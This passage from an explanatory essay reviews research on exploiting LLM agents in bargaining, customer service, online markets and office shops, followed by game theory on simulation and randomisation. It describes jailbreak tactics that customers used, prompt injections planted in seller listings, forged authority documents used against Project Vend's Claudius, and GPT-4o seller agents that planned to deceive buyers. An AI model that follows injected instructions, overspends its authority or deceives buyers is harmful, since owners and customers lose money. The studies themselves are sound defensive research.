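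Some recent models can also use exact values in a longer negotiation. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents trade two resources and told them either which resource the other preferred or exactly how much the other valued each. In the markets that gave the second agent more room to profit at the first one's expense, exact values made GPT-6 Sol agents bargain harder. Counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but reduced the total gain rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. As a share of the maximum total gain, the second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and the first agent's fell by 22.5. The failures in the car sale may therefore not carry over to the strongest models.

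When agents took more for themselves, total gains usually fell. Across all the swaps, GPT-6 Sol's combined gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8% when both sides had exact values, and GPT-5.1's fell from 97.2% to 88.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception. Its combined gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6% because its agents found better swaps. In the auctions, sellers who knew everyone's values asked for more and most buyers offered less, which left many bids below the asking prices. Claude Opus 5.5's total gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

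### Agreeing to a loss without being tricked

Knowing the other side's exact value did prevent one kind of mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept losing deals only when it didn't have this information. It had usually written in its notes that it should refuse, but in two cases it had wrongly noted that the offer was profitable.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that it is mostly weaker models that accept contracts that lose them money. Liang and Xu had nine models negotiate supply contracts with copies of themselves and told both sides to reject any such contract. The weakest group (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) still accepted one in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group, which included GPT-5.2, in none.

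Yet GPT-5.2 accepted losing splits in most of its games against the optimised opponent in the profit-driven search. The games differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a model's clean record against ordinary opponents is evidently a poor guide to how it will respond to messages selected because they work.

### Predicting preferences and predicting responses

A model of a target's preferences assigns a value *u*(*x*) to each outcome *x*. A model of its responses gives the probability *ρ*(*m*) that it will agree to message or offer *m*. For an idealised agent, the response model follows from its preferences, beliefs and decision rule. For example, anyone who knows that a homeowner follows EDT, fears termites and trusts the sender can work out that she will pay when she receives the letter.

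This calculation can fail with a language model, because the model's answer also depends on things like the first number mentioned or who the sender claims to be. GPT-OSS-120B always accepted 5 points out of 100, but an adversary that knew only its break-even point would have expected it to refuse and might never have made the offer.

An adversary can estimate *ρ*(*m*) by repeated trials, without knowing *u*. If the adversary gains *g*(*m*) from agreement and loses nothing from a refusal, the best message maximises *ρ*(*m*) · *g*(*m*). The opponent that Wang and colleagues optimised received only its final profit, not these quantities separately. Qwen3-8B was trained in a similar way. It already had the other side's limit, and learned from repeated attempts which offers and messages were profitable.

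Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, distinguished understanding a target from persuading it. A persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target did not know four of the nine relevant facts. Learning two particular facts would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to prefer a different one. The persuader therefore had to work out what the target knew and valued, then choose which facts to reveal.

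The first target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully and responded only to facts. When persuaders could see the program's information and preferences, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 65% of the time and humans 22%. When they had to find these out by asking, o3 succeeded only 6% of the time, no better than revealing facts at random, while humans succeeded 29% of the time. o3 asked fewer questions than humans did and revealed about twice as many facts.

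Then people took the program's place, with assigned values and a bonus for choosing well. When o3 couldn't see what they knew or valued, it succeeded 51% of the time, up from 6% against the program. Human persuaders succeeded 34% of the time, though with only 43 and 44 games the difference could be chance. Some of o3's improvement may have come from people volunteering information that the program gave only when asked. Still, the increase suggests that a persuader can often sway a target it has made little effort to understand.

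None of these experiments directly compares an adversary that knows a target's preferences with one that has only practised on it. Which would do better probably depends on the target. Against Moore and colleagues' program, which responded only to relevant facts, o3 had almost no success until it could see the program's information and preferences. Knowing the target's preferences should also matter more to an adversary that has only one attempt and no copy to practise on. A message found by trial and error may stop working when the target's developer updates the model, and the adversary may not know why.

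## What happens in customer service, online markets and real shops?

In a bargaining game, the target can check every offer against its break-even point. An agent that answers an airline's customers or runs a shop has to work out which requests would cost its owner money, often without an exact figure. Customers can also come back the next day with a different story.

### Customers who ask for more than the rules allow

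Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models with 100 messages from customers who wanted something they weren't supposed to get. The messages covered ten kinds of service, with ten messages for each. The models' instructions told them which company they worked for and asked them to be agreeable, keep their answers under three sentences and follow company policy. The customers used five kinds of technique:

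- **Role play:** claiming to be someone with authority, such as a regional manager.
- **Disguise:** putting the request in code or hiding it in odd formatting.
- **Splitting:** breaking the request into harmless-looking pieces and asking the agent to put them together.
- **Added text or links:** ending the request with meaningless characters, or asking the agent to open a link.
- **Overriding instructions:** telling the agent to forget its rules, or that the customer is always right.

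GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored the first reply to each message from 0 (a flat refusal) to 5 (doing everything the customer asked). Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a success for the customer, and a 4 includes promises that the agent had no authority to keep. The table shows the results for eight of the ten services.

| Service | Customers' success rate |
|---|---|
| Airline | 56% |
| Hotel | 28% |
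| Bank, car dealer, electronics retailer | 13–17% |
| Healthcare, housing, second-hand marketplace | 2–6% |

After adjusting for differences between services and judges, Zhang estimated success rates of 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 was much more vulnerable than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. Splitting a request was the most effective tactic, at 26%, and telling the agent to ignore its rules was the least effective, at 10%.

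The differences between services may have more to do with what the customers asked for. Nearly all the healthcare messages asked for medical records or access to them, while airline customers wanted things like a full refund or a free ticket change, which airline staff do sometimes grant. The airline's agent had instructions to offer goodwill "only within caps", but the caps weren't specified. The judges also scored how far the agent agreed with the customer, not whether it broke a policy. Some of the 56% may therefore be concessions that a real airline would allow. The figure is also based on only ten messages.

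The agents had no tools, so none of these replies could move any money. In a real company, the payment system might have blocked some of the promised refunds. But Zhang looked only at the first reply, and a customer who kept trying might have got more. The judges were language models that also scored their own models' replies, which adds some uncertainty. They largely agreed on which techniques worked best, but Claude sometimes refused to score the disguised messages.

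These customers could only send messages, and they were guessing at what would work, because every model received the same fixed messages. An undeserved refund would cost the company money, and a leaked record would harm a patient or hotel guest.

### Sellers and shopping agents

In online markets, the agent is often the buyer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market in which language models shop for customers and other models answer for the businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If any of these is missing, the meal is worth nothing to the customer, who still has to pay for it, so the agent would have done better to buy nothing.

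To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues had some businesses put false or misleading text in their descriptions. They claimed awards they hadn't won, invented happy customers or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Some used prompt injections that posed as system instructions to choose that business. A stronger version announced an emergency and told agents not to contact competitors.

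Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the emergency message had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also won extra business from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The sellers hadn't adapted their text to any of these models, so the results don't show how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 would resist a seller who had practised on it.

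All the models also favored the first offer they received, which a seller could exploit without saying anything false. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions, despite its resistance to false claims. Even when GPT-4.1's bias was weakest, it chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%. A seller who knows this can win customers by answering quickly, and has less reason to offer a good price.

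Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good. The risk is greater when an agent contacts businesses that don't suit the customer and one of them answers first. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents were accepting early offers from unsuitable businesses, which may partly explain the fall. Any business that made a better offer too late also loses out.

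### Sellers that learn when to cheat

In Microsoft's market, the researchers wrote the text that the manipulative businesses used. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the sellers decided for themselves whether to cheat. GPT-4o played all the sellers and buyers. Each round, a seller chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to advertise them, and a buyer learned the true quality only after paying.

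The platform set the prices so that sellers could earn more by lying about quality. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one if it described them honestly, but $6 on a low-quality item it advertised as high-quality. The deceived buyer lost $4, which it could have avoided by not buying.

Lei and colleagues compared two sets of market rules. Under the simpler rules, buyers could only rate sellers, and the ratings appeared after a delay. Under the other rules, a seller could also back its claim with a deposit, called a warrant, which was $8 for an item advertised as high-quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false.

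A seller caught this way lost $2 instead of gaining $6, and the buyer gained $3. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *q*, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8*q* dollars from it, which is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale when *q* is above 25%. The deposit can therefore discourage cheating even if buyers let most false claims pass.

| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
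|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality items sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With deposits, the share of sales that involved cheating fell from about 13% to 3%, and buyers and sellers both earned more. Buyers as a group gained even with only ratings to rely on, so they were right to take part in the market, but each deceived buyer would have done better to refuse that item.

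The sellers exploited the timing of the ratings more than knowledge of individual buyers. When Lei and colleagues questioned them before they acted, every seller showed that it intended to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. In 63% of cases, sellers considered leaving and returning under a new identity, and in 43% they planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings appeared. The questions may have given the sellers some of these ideas, but the false sales show that they did cheat.

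Lei and colleagues then sent the sellers messages about rising fees, debts or a price war. With deposits, the sellers sold an average of no items under false claims in the runs about fees and one in the runs about debts. In the price-war runs they sold eight, almost as many as the ten with ratings alone. Lei and colleagues attribute these false sales to squeezed profit margins, but the platform set all the prices, so the price war seems to have existed only in the messages.

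The messages also make it harder to judge how much the deposits helped. In the markets with only ratings, false sales fell from 46 to between 7 and 10 when sellers received messages and could communicate, a larger drop than the deposits produced. The experiment had only five runs of each kind and used one rather old model in every role, so it is better evidence that deposits can work than of how well they work.

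### A negotiating competition with time to practise

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe a competition, led from MIT, in which people could practise on the target model. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times over the sale of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

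All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, at a setting that made its answers fairly consistent. Before the final round, the entrants had five days to test their instructions in practice negotiations. They didn't know what instructions their opponents would use, but they could learn how the model they all shared tended to respond.

The agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The entrant who designed the agent worked for a company that sells AI negotiation services to large firms.

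This result seems to conflict with the grocery negotiations run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, in which agents that knew the other side's limit got the smaller share. The winning agent may have done better here because its instructions told it exactly how to use what it had learned. It could refuse to settle for less than the opponent had already shown it might accept, while the grocery agents had to work out their own strategy.

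The tactic hurt the agent's ratings. Agents in the competition also rated how satisfied they were with each negotiation, and the ratings this agent received from its opponents were in the bottom 4%. The best agent overall prepared carefully before each negotiation and had instructions not to reveal its preparations. It reached a deal 81% of the time, won more for itself than about 93% of the agents and still left its opponents among the most satisfied.

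Opponents could walk away, so the prompt injection relied entirely on how they responded. But Vaccaro and colleagues don't report how often opponents accepted terms worse than no deal, so the winning agent may have exploited some and out-bargained others. Nobody lost real money, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real possessions and no deliberate manipulation. For a week in December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them, with $100 each to spend. The agents interviewed the employees about what they wanted, then traded without consulting them again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

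Anthropic also ran three copies of the market that didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of them, each employee had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

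The employees didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. The employees had written their instructions without any practice, unlike the competition's entrants.

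The employees had told their agents what they were willing to pay or accept, so these were worse bargains, not evidence of exploitation. But an owner who can't tell a poor bargain from a good one has no reason to change the agent or its instructions, so an adversary could keep using the same approach.

### Shops where customers can talk to the manager

Some agents have already lost real money to people who talked to them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit. It chose what to stock, set the prices and answered customers through the office messaging system.

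Employees soon talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed that this was a problem. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

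Claudius's failure to learn made it more predictable, because a request that had worked once was likely to work again. Most customers made requests without knowing whether they would work, but they shared an office and could easily tell each other which ones had.

Some of the shop's losses had causes other than persuasion. The largest came after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking its costs. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. The shop's final balance therefore doesn't measure how much customers took by manipulating Claudius.

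*Project Vend: Phase two* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a second trial, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Financial decisions needed approval from a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive.

Claudius now gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, and the shop lost money in far fewer weeks. The chief executive refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the checks before each quote helped more than the chief executive did, and notes that both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

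The employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so some of the improvement may have come from easier customers. Some had moved on to new tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars for less than the market price. One asked to lock in a January price for a large amount of onions. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract in which each side would pay the other if the market price moved, until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

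### Seventy journalists and a forged board decision

Anthropic then let outsiders try. In an account that To Vima republished, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal describes three weeks with Claudius in the newspaper's office in late 2025. The earlier version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules when only a few people could message it, before nearly 70 journalists joined.

One journalist, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another journalist cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt. The newspaper returned the PlayStation.

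After a week, the newer version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive, took over and refused price cuts for a while. Long then gave Claudius forged documents stating that the shop's purpose was to bring fun to the newspaper's staff, and that its board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to the chief executive, which raised doubts but finally accepted it, and everything was free again.

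The journalists could damage the shop only through what Claudius agreed to do. Long hadn't run a copy of Claudius or worked out its responses in advance, but she could keep trying different stories until one worked. The forged documents also show some understanding of the target, because they were aimed at the one agent that could overrule Claudius. False claims of authority had also worked in the profit-driven search.

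Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which built the shop, suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as its conversations grew longer. They also said the model had fewer safeguards than the public version. Both explanations are plausible, but a shop with regular customers would also build up a long history, and some customers could gain more than a free snack.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices. Luna refused an NBC News (2026) reporter's request for a discount on a candle. That is a better answer than Claudius might have given, but one polite request is a much easier test than 140 messages or a forged board decision.

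An agent can also lose money without customers manipulating it. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that a Gemini agent running a café in Stockholm spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in about a month and took only $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending was for setting up the café, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and tinned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited memory of earlier orders.

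## When does it help to be predictable, and when does randomness protect?

The journalists got free goods from Claudius by finding out which stories it would accept. But a business may also want people to know how its agent will behave, since few people would trust an agent with their savings if it might steal them. Kovařík and colleagues study both effects in what they call simulation games, which add one move to an ordinary game. Before acting, one player can pay to run the other player, an AI, in a sandbox and learn what it will do.

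### Letting a customer look inside

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The table shows gains and losses in thousands of dollars.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
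|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | Alice +25, Bobble +25 | Alice −100, Bobble +150 |
| Alice walks out | nothing for either | nothing for either |

Bobble would earn more by defecting if Alice trusted it, so she walks out. Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI. She trusts the AI if it cooperates in the simulation and walks out otherwise.

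This doesn't lead to perfect honesty. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by not checking, and if she never checked, Bobble would defect. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both sides vary what they do:

1. Let *d* be the chance that the AI defects. Trusting it blindly is worth 25 − 125*d* to Alice, and simulating it first is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 7. The two are equal when *d* is 7%.
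2. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice checks. By defecting, it earns 150 if she doesn't check and nothing if she does. The two are equal when she skips the check one time in six, so she simulates with probability 5/6.
3. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both got nothing when she walked out.

Cheaper simulation would not make Alice simulate more often, because her rate of 5/6 depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If simulation cost $1,000, she would still simulate five times out of six, but the AI would defect only 1% of the time and her average gain would be $23,750. If simulation cost more than $20,000, the deal would collapse.

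Sharing the code also doesn't guarantee a deal. If Alice thinks the AI is at least 72% likely to defect, a simulation isn't worth $7,000 to her, and she leaves without running one. Kovařík and colleagues prove only that a better outcome for both sides becomes possible when simulation is cheap enough and distrust is the only obstacle, except in some games with tied payoffs.

Programs that can read each other's code may not need to pay for a check. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2004 result by Tennenholtz on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both players submit programs that can read each other's code, they can cooperate even when they play only once. For example, a program could cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither can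 gain by switching to another.

### Why the predicted player may come out ahead

The predicted player is in effect a Stackelberg leader, so its designer can choose the strategy that gets the most favourable reply from the other player. Bobble benefits from openness because Alice's best reply to a cooperative AI is to trust it.

In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, the commitment game, only the simulated player benefits. The simulator's payoff comes first in each cell.

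| | AI plays Left | AI plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for the AI whatever the simulator does. The simulator can rely on that, so it plays Down and gets 2, and the AI gets 1. But if the simulator is going to simulate the AI first, the owner should make the AI play Right. The simulator's best reply is then Up, which gives the AI 2 and the simulator only 1. The simulator loses half its payoff even though simulating is free and optional.

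The old outcome remains an equilibrium if looking is free, but not if someone pays the simulator to look. The simulator would do better if it could show that it couldn't look. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites the economist Thomas Schelling for the general point that ignorance can be a strategic advantage.

An agent gets the leader's advantage only if someone chose its strategy with the predictor in mind. An AI that habitually played Left would still get 1, no matter how many people could read its code.

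### When being read only hurts

In a zero-sum game, the predicted player gains nothing by moving first, because any reply that helps the predictor hurts the predicted player. Suppose an AI and a predictor each pick a number from 1 to 10. The AI pays the predictor $1 if the numbers match, and the predictor pays the AI $1 if they don't. If the predictor can't simulate the AI, the AI can choose at random and win 80 cents a round on average. If the predictor can simulate the AI for free and foresee its number, the AI loses $1 every round. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, the option to simulate never hurts the simulator and never helps the player it simulates.

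Prediction can also hurt both sides. In another example, one player invites the other to join a start-up that would earn each of them 100. The partner will keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and the first player would go to jail for a wrong guess, so he has little to fear. But if she could easily simulate him choosing the password, she would steal the money. He foresees this and turns down the project, so neither earns anything.

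In both examples, the simulation reveals the AI's exact choice even if the AI picks at random. This is realistic for many programs, because ordinary software produces "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value called a seed, so a copy with the same seed produces the same numbers. It is less realistic for a program that gets its numbers from a device measuring physical noise.

### Randomness the predictor can't foresee

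*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) covers a weaker predictor, which learns the AI's probabilities but not which action it will take. In rock-paper-scissors, this predictor gains no advantage from simulating a robot that plays each throw with probability one third, because knowing those probabilities doesn't help to beat it.

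The robot has to make the random choice itself, after the predictor has studied it. If its owner instead randomly picked a robot that always plays rock, always plays paper or always plays scissors, simulating that robot would reveal its throw. A company that randomly picked one fixed set of instructions for its agent would have the same problem.

The same randomness that protects the robot in rock-paper-scissors prevents cooperation when the other player needs to trust the robot. In the 2024 version of the trust game, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000, and if it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 to Bob. Simulating the robot costs $2,000. If Alice could foresee the robot's exact action, she and Bob could reach an equilibrium in which it defected only 2% of the time and she gained an average of $17,600.

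Now suppose she learns only that the robot cooperates with probability *q*. Trusting it is worth 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*), or 120*q* − 100, in thousands of dollars. The deal then unravels:

1. A robot that always cooperates would earn Alice's trust, but so would one that cooperates 99% of the time, and that one earns Bob more.
2. Bob can go down to 102/120, or 85%, before Alice's gain from trusting no longer covers the $2,000 she spent on the simulation.
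3. Once she has paid for the simulation, though, that money is gone whatever she does. She will still trust a robot that cooperates 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3%, so Bob chooses that rate.
4. Alice foresees that she would gain nothing from trusting the robot, so she doesn't pay to simulate it.
5. If she trusted it without looking, Bob would send a robot that always defects. She therefore walks out, as she would have done without simulation.

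Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't make both players better off in any game where the AI sees the other player's move before acting. Bob would average $20,000 if Alice could foresee exactly what his robot would do, but he loses that money because he is free to randomise.

Alice can save the deal if she has a more cautious way to trust. Suppose she can secretly register the business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks. With this partial trust, each side gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects, Alice loses only $25,000 and Bob gains $25,000. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 (about 88.2%) of the time. Below that, she switches to partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he has a reason not to lower the robot's cooperation rate any further.

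In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates with 88.2% probability, but 8% of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. With these payoffs, she gains about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200.

Randomness that the predictor can't foresee also solves the password problem. Even if she learns that her partner generates his password at random, this doesn't help her guess it. He can therefore be open about how he will treat her without giving away his password.

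### Should an agent pay for a coin?

In the puzzle called Death in Damascus, a man meets Death, who tells him they will meet again tomorrow. Death has already chosen to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, based on a nearly infallible prediction of where the man will go. The man survives only if he goes to the other city. Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to choose the city. Death can't foresee how the coin will land, so the toss raises the man's chance of surviving from almost nothing to a half.

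*On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation by Lu, sets out Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends buying the coin toss. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let *q* be the man's probability that Death is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is then worth 10*q*, and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − *q*). These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more. The coin toss is worth 5 minus the fee, so one of the cities always looks better than the toss. An EDT agent facing a perfect predictor expects to die in whichever city it chooses, so it would pay up to 5 for the toss.

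The man can't ignore Death, so Death's leverage over him doesn't come from information alone. But the reasoning is the same as in the Adversarial Offer, where at least one of the two boxes always looked worth buying.

Levinstein and Soares discuss a version where the man values his life at $1,000 and must pay $1 to travel to Aleppo. If he keeps revising his beliefs as he deliberates, he ends up 50.05% likely to stay and 49.95% likely to go. They let him toss a mental coin with these odds, but assume that Death can predict the toss too. He dies either way, and nearly half the time he also wastes a dollar on what MIRI calls "a pointless flight from Death". By the same calculation, he would still go 40% of the time if the journey cost $200.

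Defenders of CDT reply that the man can randomise for free. If he is indifferent between the cities, something has to break the tie, and he can no more predict the result than a coin toss. *Dicing with death*, a blog post that shares the title of Ahmed's paper, points out that the outcome depends on what Death can foresee.

| What Death can foresee | Average result for CDT | Average result for EDT |
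|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the third case, where Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. According to the post, CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided there, because a man who knew he was undecided would expect to die and would prefer anything else. Deciding to toss the coin isn't stable either. Once he was sure he would toss it, he would think Death equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of surviving without the fee. The post concludes that CDT may have no stable answer, but that deciding to toss the coin is the best of the unstable ones, so even this defence of CDT comes close to recommending the coin.

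Lu doubts that the third case makes sense. Death might predict from the man's past behaviour, but the man has never faced this choice before. Death might simulate the man's reasoning, but that would only show that he ends up undecided. The doubt is reasonable for people, but a predictor that runs a copy of an ordinary program can reproduce how the program breaks ties and still be unable to predict physical noise.

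Lu also argues that buying the coin toss is wrong even if Death has these powers, and compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. The first goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment, so the gadget spoils his prediction and is worth using. As the kicker walks onto the pitch, the second decides which way to dive, then closes his eyes. Lu says the gadget is useless against him because it can't change his decision.

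Yet kickers who used the gadget against the second goalkeeper would score about half the time, while kickers who didn't would score about 1% of the time. Lu accepts that CDT agents do badly in such cases but blames the situation, as defenders of taking both boxes do in Newcomb's problem. The dispute matters less to someone building a program, because installing a source of physical randomness before anyone has studied the program can change what a predictor learns, so even CDT can recommend paying for it.

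Random choice is also hard to justify in general. An average of several options can't be better than the best of them, so an agent that takes the world as fixed never has to randomise. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, examines several justifications for choosing at random and finds that random choice is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

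### Can language models randomise?

Language models sample their words at random. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether this makes them hard to predict, using six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the main game, two players each choose one of two options at the same time, and one player wants to match the other. In one version, the matcher gets $80 if both choose the first option, $20 if both choose the second and $10 otherwise. The opponent gets $20 if the choices differ and $10 if they match.

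In equilibrium, the matcher chooses the first option only half the time, despite the $80 prize, because the opponent could exploit any other mixture. When the top prize was this large relative to the others, all six models, if they reasoned before answering, chose the first option at least 95% of the time. An opponent who knew this would choose the second option and earn at least $19.50 on average, compared with $15 in equilibrium. The model would earn little more than $10, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium. People in an earlier experiment chose the first option about as often, so this weakness isn't unique to language models.

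When both matches had the same payoff, the models nearly always chose the option listed first in the prompt. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its answers as the matcher. An adversary who writes the message also decides the order of the options.

The models were no better at following stated odds. When Foster told them to choose an option two-thirds of the time, they chose it in 98.8% to 100% of cases. But when they were shown their earlier choices, five of the six models switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions at even odds, so an opponent could predict their choices by guessing that they would switch.

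Foster then let the models request random numbers. When the odds were stated, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. In the matching game, though, the models could choose whether to use the numbers. Claude Haiku 5.5 nearly always did and GPT-6 Luna usually did, and an informed opponent made no clear profit from either. Against the other four models, the same opponent could earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. When the prizes were unequal, Gemma 4 requested a number in only 7% of its decisions.

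The models often stated the right mixture of options but did not play it. In a sample of written reasoning, Gemma 4 always worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single option, in one case because "I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) had reported the same gap.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) suggests that models are predictable partly because of the extra training that turns them into helpful assistants. Models without that training were harder to exploit in rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an adversary that could query the model before moving.

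Prompting can help even without outside random numbers. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model writes out a random string and derives its choice from it. This helped a model stay competitive with a strong opponent in 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, where an ordinary prompt left biases that the opponent could exploit. When the operator knows the right odds, Foster's results favour the simpler fix of giving the model those odds and a supply of random numbers.

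### Openness, randomness or secrecy

Randomness is useful mainly when an opponent could exploit any fixed choice. Foster's examples are shops that hold sales at random so that rivals can't anticipate their prices, and tax authorities that choose whom to audit at random. By contrast, most of the targets in the bargaining experiments could refuse a losing deal. If GPT-OSS-120B had accepted its 95–5 splits only half the time, at random, it would still have lost 12.5 points a game on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by predictably refusing them every time.

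An agent that reliably refuses losing deals may gain from letting others know this, because they then have less reason to look for messages that would change its mind. But it should usually keep its reservation value secret. An opponent who knew that a seller would accept anything above $40 could offer $41. Many of the language models in the grocery negotiations, however, failed to use such knowledge.

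Openness helps most when the other side mainly worries that the agent will cheat. It also has to be credible. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) warn that an owner could share fake source code or change the program after sharing it.

Secrecy is an alternative when the agent can't randomise and the other side would use predictions of its behaviour against it. Secrecy is hard to maintain if the agent is built on a public model, but the operator can still hide the agent's instructions and make testing slower or more expensive.

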